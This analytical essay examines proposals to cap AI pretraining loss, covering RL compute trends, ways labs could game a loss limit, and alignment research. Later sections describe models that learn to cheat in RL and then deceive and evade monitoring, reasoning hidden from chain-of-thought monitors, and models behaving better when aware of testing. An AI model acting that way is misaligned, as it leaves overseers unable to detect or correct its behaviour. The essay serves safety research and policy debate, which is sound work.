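OpenAI is the best-known example of a company that kept improving its models without a much better base model. Loss figures from OpenAI's own Pachocki show this: they are nearly flat from GPT-4o to o3, then fall steeply from early 2026.

Outsiders infer from this that OpenAI made o1 and o3 by running RL on GPT-4o's base, or on a slightly updated copy. That is likely, but equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base. Anthropic may also have reused one base, for a shorter time, for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, whose losses are also equal.

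We can also only infer why OpenAI didn't quickly build its reasoning models on GPT-4.5's better base. The simplest explanation is the amount of compute required. RL compute rises in proportion to the number of active parameters, so each rollout takes five times as much compute on a base with five times as many active parameters. As long as RL on the smaller base still brought large gains, a bigger base was a poor use of the same processors.

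Even less is certain about the new base, code-named Spud. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* guesses its size from the memory of the servers that would run it: 6 to 7 trillion parameters in total and perhaps 800 billion active, about 16 times V4-Pro's active count. The estimate depends on assumptions about hardware and prices and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

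The falling loss may come partly from further pretraining of existing bases, as well as from new ones. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic are probably continuing to pretrain existing models between releases. He guesses that Fable 5.2 has the same base as Fable 5 with more training, while Opus 5.5 benefits from newer pretraining methods. If so, labs have an option between reusing an old base unchanged and training a new one.

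### Where the compute goes

RL now appears to take most of the compute at the two companies. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined:

| Share of all compute | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training, including RL | 5% | 55% |

The rest includes running models for customers. These are outside estimates, and the later ones are partly projections. If the companies' total compute has grown more than 9.6-fold since early 2024, they use more compute for pretraining now than they did then, even if its share is smaller.

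The estimate puts post-training at 89% of the compute for the two stages together, whereas the chess experiments predicted that the best share for RL was 20% to 28%. The chess figure is for one model, while the estimate covers everything the companies train, including experiments and possibly many RL runs on the same base model, so the two aren't directly comparable. The estimate does make it more plausible that, as dprkay suspects, RL's share can't double again.

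Lambert says RL takes so much compute because agent tasks last hours or days, long attempts need a lot of memory, and other language models often have to grade the results. Monitoring also takes compute, about 20% as much as the inference it covers, according to OpenAI.

Anthropic's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train seems hard to reconcile with this. According to backslashN, Sam McCandlish, who made the statement, clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL. 10²⁶ operations is about ten times the estimate for pretraining V4-Pro.

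Several things could explain the apparent conflict. The statement covers "most" models, and Nesov notes that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. It also refers to the compute used to train individual models, whereas Kaplan, as reported by 机器之心, says that a developer also needs large amounts of compute for experiments and synthetic data. It is unclear whether a model's total would include the RL used to train any specialist models that served as its teachers.

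RL can take up a much larger share of a company's processor time than of its computing operations. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, but processors spend much of the generation time waiting for memory. Xiaomi calls generating rollouts the dominant bottleneck in RL, and adds that a few very long rollouts can leave many processors idle.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposes to track three things publicly, including the allocation of compute. Regular such figures from several labs would be much better evidence than outside estimates.

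### What a new base costs

When a lab replaces its base model, it has to repeat the RL, because the earlier RL changed the old model's parameters, which the new model doesn't share. If RL really takes several times as much compute as pretraining, repeating it could use most of the compute needed for a new base model.

A lab can reuse some of its post-training work on a new base model, because the tasks, automatic checks and computing environments don't depend on the base. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, according to 机器之心. Anthropic put four models of different sizes, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, through post-training as one batch. A lab could also use its old specialist models as the first teachers of a new base, much as Z.ai reused its earlier checkpoints. This is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens, and V4 kept nearly all of V3's vocabulary. But the old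 teachers would only bring the new base up to their own level, and RL would have to continue from there.

Staying with the old base avoids all this and lets a lab benefit immediately from each improvement in the RL recipe. But further RL brings smaller and smaller gains, as it did in the chess experiments. A better base can also take less compute to run. V4-Flash's base beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests with about a third as many active parameters, so each rollout should take roughly a third of the operations. But it scored lower on the MATH benchmark (57% against 60.5%) and on one of the two programming tests.

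Jean-Stanislas Denain, then at Epoch AI, speculated in an interview with Lambert (2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*) that each team inside a lab follows its own indicators. A pretraining team might track compute multipliers, which measure how much less compute a new method needs for the same result. People then have to guess how the teams' improvements will combine in the final model.

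A pretraining team that aims only for lower loss might leave out worked reasoning that hardly affects the loss but helps RL a great deal. A post-training team might be tempted to keep an old base model, because a new one will usually score worse at first than an old one after months of RL. For example, a team that compared only the scores of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have kept o3's older base. A fairer test is to give both bases the same short run of RL and compare how fast they improve, though small trials can give the wrong ranking, as Khatri and colleagues found with batch sizes.

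## Whether limiting pretraining would slow AI progress

If RL can only build on what a base model supplies, a limit on base models would also limit everything that developers make from them. Pachocki proposed such a limit in the essay that disclosed OpenAI's loss figures. For it to slow AI progress, four claims have to be true:

1. What a model can do after RL depends on how good its base model is.
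2. Pretraining loss is a good measure of the base model.
3. Developers can't get the same progress from more RL on a capped base.
4. Labs report their loss honestly and on a common scale.

Even a limit that worked could do harm if it pushed developers towards more dangerous methods, and Kaplan thinks it might.

### The proposed limits

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, in which Pachocki asks developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a limit on perplexity is also a limit on loss. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of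 misbehaviour.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't claim to know what they will be. The passage doesn't set the limit at that level or any other. OpenAI's unreleased November model already had a loss of 0.732. At the rate of decline that Cotra and colleagues estimated for the months since February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

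According to 机器之心, Pachocki chose loss because it summarises many abilities in one number, doesn't reach a maximum as benchmarks do, and can serve as a warning of abilities that nobody tests for yet. Developers can also measure it before RL, which may carry risks of its own.

A loss limit would also account for gains in pretraining efficiency, unlike the training compute thresholds that governments have often used to decide which models to regulate. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. But neither a loss limit nor a threshold on pretraining compute would account for progress in RL. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned AI laws largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods.

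Pachocki concedes four weaknesses of the measure, which Larsen and colleagues list. Losses are hard to compare across labs, and a loss figure doesn't correspond to any test that a developer could use to decide what to do. The measure also leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach on the test text.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed some training on their own. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft.

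### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

The controlled experiments support the first claim, at least for small models. RL achieves little when the base model almost never succeeds, and in chess a lower pretraining loss led to larger gains from RL. But limiting loss would constrain labs less than limiting the quality of base models. Models with the same loss can have very different coverage, and a lab at the limit could still prepare its base model better for RL by mid-training it on worked reasoning.

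Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't measure what RL adds. As 机器之心 explains, a limit just below o3's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 is more capable. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in about a year, gaining 22 points on Anthropic's index at almost the same loss, so a limit at GPT-4o's loss would hardly have slowed the company during that year.

The most direct estimate of the effect of a limit comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted

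score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date),

where the score is Epoch AI's public index. Ivanov corrected the losses for differences between tokenizers and measured them on text newer than any of the models' training data. The coefficient c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (35% to 75%). The result was about the same for web text, code and a third mixture of data. If it carried over to a limit, developers would need about 23 months for the progress they now make in 12.

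That number could be wrong in either direction. The coefficient c includes every improvement that didn't show up in the loss, such as distillation from stronger models. A limit that also held back those stronger models would remove part of this gain. But labs now divide their people and processors between pretraining and post-training, and under a limit they would move more of both to RL. Partly for this reason, Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, and calls a halving the most that a limit could achieve. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 was much faster than 6.9 points a year, but it came from the one-off introduction of large-scale RL.

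A limit would therefore probably slow progress without stopping it. The limit would matter much less if Larsen and colleagues are right that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, because such a system could build more capable models despite the limit. The Rupture Brief reports Pachocki's view that current models help researchers turn ideas into working results but don't yet drive a research programme.

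### Making a model look worse than it is

Labs normally try to lower their loss, but under a limit, a lab near the threshold would benefit from a higher loss figure. Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily produce one.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, and therefore gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The model may be extremely capable, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite, which any auditor would notice.

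Making a model overconfident is a less conspicuous way to raise its loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity, because greater confidence can raise perplexity unless accuracy rises enough with it. Suppose a model faces many choices between two tokens, gives its favourite a probability of 0.8 each time, and is right 80% of the time. Its loss is 0.50. If the developer doubles the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, the favourite's probability rises to 0.94 and the loss to 0.62. The model still has the same favourite every time, and the change can be undone at any time by the developer or by an auditor who thinks to look for it.

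Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 relates them, are closer to normal research decisions. A lab could lower the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, switch to a design that doesn't predict one token after another, or leave the test data in a format the model hasn't learned. Each choice can raise the measured loss without weakening the model after RL. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so raising it doesn't hurt the lab. But to lower its score on an index of general capability, the lab would have to make its product worse or lie about the result.

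Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch much of this by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by briefly training the model further to bring out abilities the lab had hidden. Cases are harder when nobody can say whether a change is gaming. For example, a lab might start predicting several tokens at once because this trains better models. Davidmanheim still considers a base model's loss harder to game than most alternatives, and Kaplan accepts that scrutiny from regulators might deter labs from trying.

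### One limit for different tokenizers

Davidmanheim's main objection concerns fairness between companies. Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two companies' models give the same file the same probability, with a negative logarithm of 760, and the common limit is 0.70 per token:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
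| Tokens in the file | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Allowed under a limit of 0.70 | Yes | No |

Company B would have to stop even though its model predicts the file no better than company A's. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* corrects this by multiplying the loss per token by the number of tokens, which gives the total loss for the text, and dividing by a common token count. With a common count of 1,000, both companies score 0.76.

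According to Davidmanheim, OpenAI's Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam quickly replied that such adjustments are easy and that OpenAI hadn't made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim answers that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why a common rule needs correcting.

The correction works only if everyone uses the same test text, but OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared data set. The third party would have to keep the text from the labs or replace it regularly, so that no model trains on it. Ivanov's comparison shows that a shared test is practical for open models. For closed models, an outside evaluator would need access to the base model's probabilities, which companies rarely give. Mowshowitz would at first only track each company's progress on its own scale.

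### Research saved for later

A lab that can't use a better pretraining method can still develop one. Larsen and colleagues call progress that labs have made but not yet used an overhang. If OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements at the recent rate during a six-month limit, they could lower the loss by about 0.08 in the first training run after the limit ended, which is more than the November model would need to reach 0.68. Another developer could also steal the methods and use them immediately. Lorica attributes a similar warning to Kaplan, that labs could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

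Larsen and colleagues don't consider this a decisive objection. Nearly every way of slowing AI builds up some reserve. For example, labs that move processors from capability research to safety can move them back, and labs that delay releasing finished models have stronger models waiting. A reserve is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Labs could also lift the limit gradually or keep it permanently. Pachocki's version would create a somewhat smaller reserve than a cap on all capabilities, because post-training could continue.

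They conclude that even a simple version, in which labs train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, would be good, though other ways of slowing AI would be better. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki's essay doesn't name one. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. An existing standard can be amended, and they think this advantage probably outweighs the danger that a weak standard will crowd out a stronger one.

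Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, is less favourable. He would rather limit the compute available for AI research, and he doubts that developers will soon have strong evidence that continuing is safe. If that is right, a demanding milestone could keep the limit in place for a long time, and labs would be under pressure to accept an easier one.

### Whether more RL would be more dangerous

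Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards smaller, cheaper base models with much more RL, which "may be a more dangerous path". Labs could even move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

RL rewards any attempt that passes the check, including one that cheats. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem honestly in 0.1% of attempts and fools the checker in 1%. About 91% of the successes that RL reinforces are then cheats. If a stronger base model solves the problem honestly in 20% of attempts and still cheats in 1%, the share of cheats falls to about 5%. This is some reason to worry about using RL to train weak base models on hard problems, though a stronger base model may also be better at finding ways to cheat.

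Flawed rewards can cause misbehaviour beyond the task being trained. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary, summarises an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive and evade monitoring, even in situations unlike those in training. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has linked some recent incidents of misbehaviour to faulty RL environments. This is good evidence that flawed rewards are dangerous, but weaker evidence for Kaplan's comparison, which also requires that a better base model would reduce the danger.

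For that, Kaplan offers the results of an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training as one batch. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed awareness of being tested more often than the other models, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison also doesn't include the case in dispute, a small base model made as capable as a large one by extra RL.

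The main argument on the other side is that better base models are harder to monitor. Most current monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that a lower pretraining loss improves a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. The proposal cites this study, which Pachocki co-wrote, as a reason to expect current auditing methods to get worse. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the same relationship.

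However, the OpenAI study also found that RL and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model. A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down, and one that can control its written reasoning may have no incentive to do so.

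Kaplan accepts that better pretraining makes monitoring harder in this respect, but replies that the monitoring models can improve too. Kaplan still considers it riskier to limit pretraining while RL grows without restriction. Neither side has shown which danger is greater. Kaplan's evidence is mostly about whether models are inclined to misbehave, while OpenAI's is about whether people would notice if they did.

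### What the pretraining text teaches about AI

Pretraining content also affects how a model behaves, though both sides treat pretraining mainly as a source of capability. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this effect by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They removed most of that text for one model. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. One model's documents described the systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

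The test questions describe a dilemma and offer one aligned and one misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Main questions | Questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
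| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of the main questions, so the results on those questions partly reflect direct preparation for the test. The results in the second column are more convincing because the additional documents covered none of its 1,503 questions.

The benefit persisted after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

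Adding the documents only during the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. In every experiment, the average score on seven capability benchmarks fell by no more than 4 points. A lab could therefore apply the method to an existing base model without crossing a loss limit.

The results come from fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, and none of the models went through RL with verifiable rewards, so the results don't show whether good habits from pretraining would survive the intensive RL that worries Kaplan. They do show that two base models of similar capability can have very different behavioral tendencies, which a limit on loss would not account for.

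### What to measure instead, and what would settle the dispute

According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track other measures, including a general capability score taken after RL, internal tests of whether models can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research still involves people. Evaluators embedded in the companies would test unreleased models. Developers would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capability research.

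Unlike Pachocki's limit, these measures would count gains from RL. But a score taken after RL gives developers no warning before RL begins, and a waiting period doesn't prevent anyone from training the model. The two proposals are compatible, since Pachocki's limits would also use measurements other than perplexity.

An outside evaluator could repeat Ivanov's analysis on the leading companies' models, using one private test text, to help find out how much a limit would slow progress. The results would show how fast those models have improved at a fixed loss, but not how fast they would improve if labs focused entirely on RL. Companies could test that directly by giving several existing base models as much RL as the models can benefit from.

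On monitoring, draganover asks every frontier lab to publish, as OpenAI has, how its base models' loss relates to the length of the tasks its models can complete without written reasoning. If the relationship is similar across companies, developers could use it to limit pretraining, stopping at the loss below which models could probably do dangerous work without written reasoning.

To test Kaplan's claim about RL, a lab would have to build two equally capable models, one from a weaker base with a lot of RL and one from a stronger base with less, and compare how often each misbehaves and how often monitors catch it. If the first model misbehaved more and was no easier to monitor, a limit on pretraining alone would make things worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which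 training pressures make a trait more common during RL. This method could help a lab tell whether the extra misbehavior came from the weaker base, the additional RL, or a few faulty environments it could repair.
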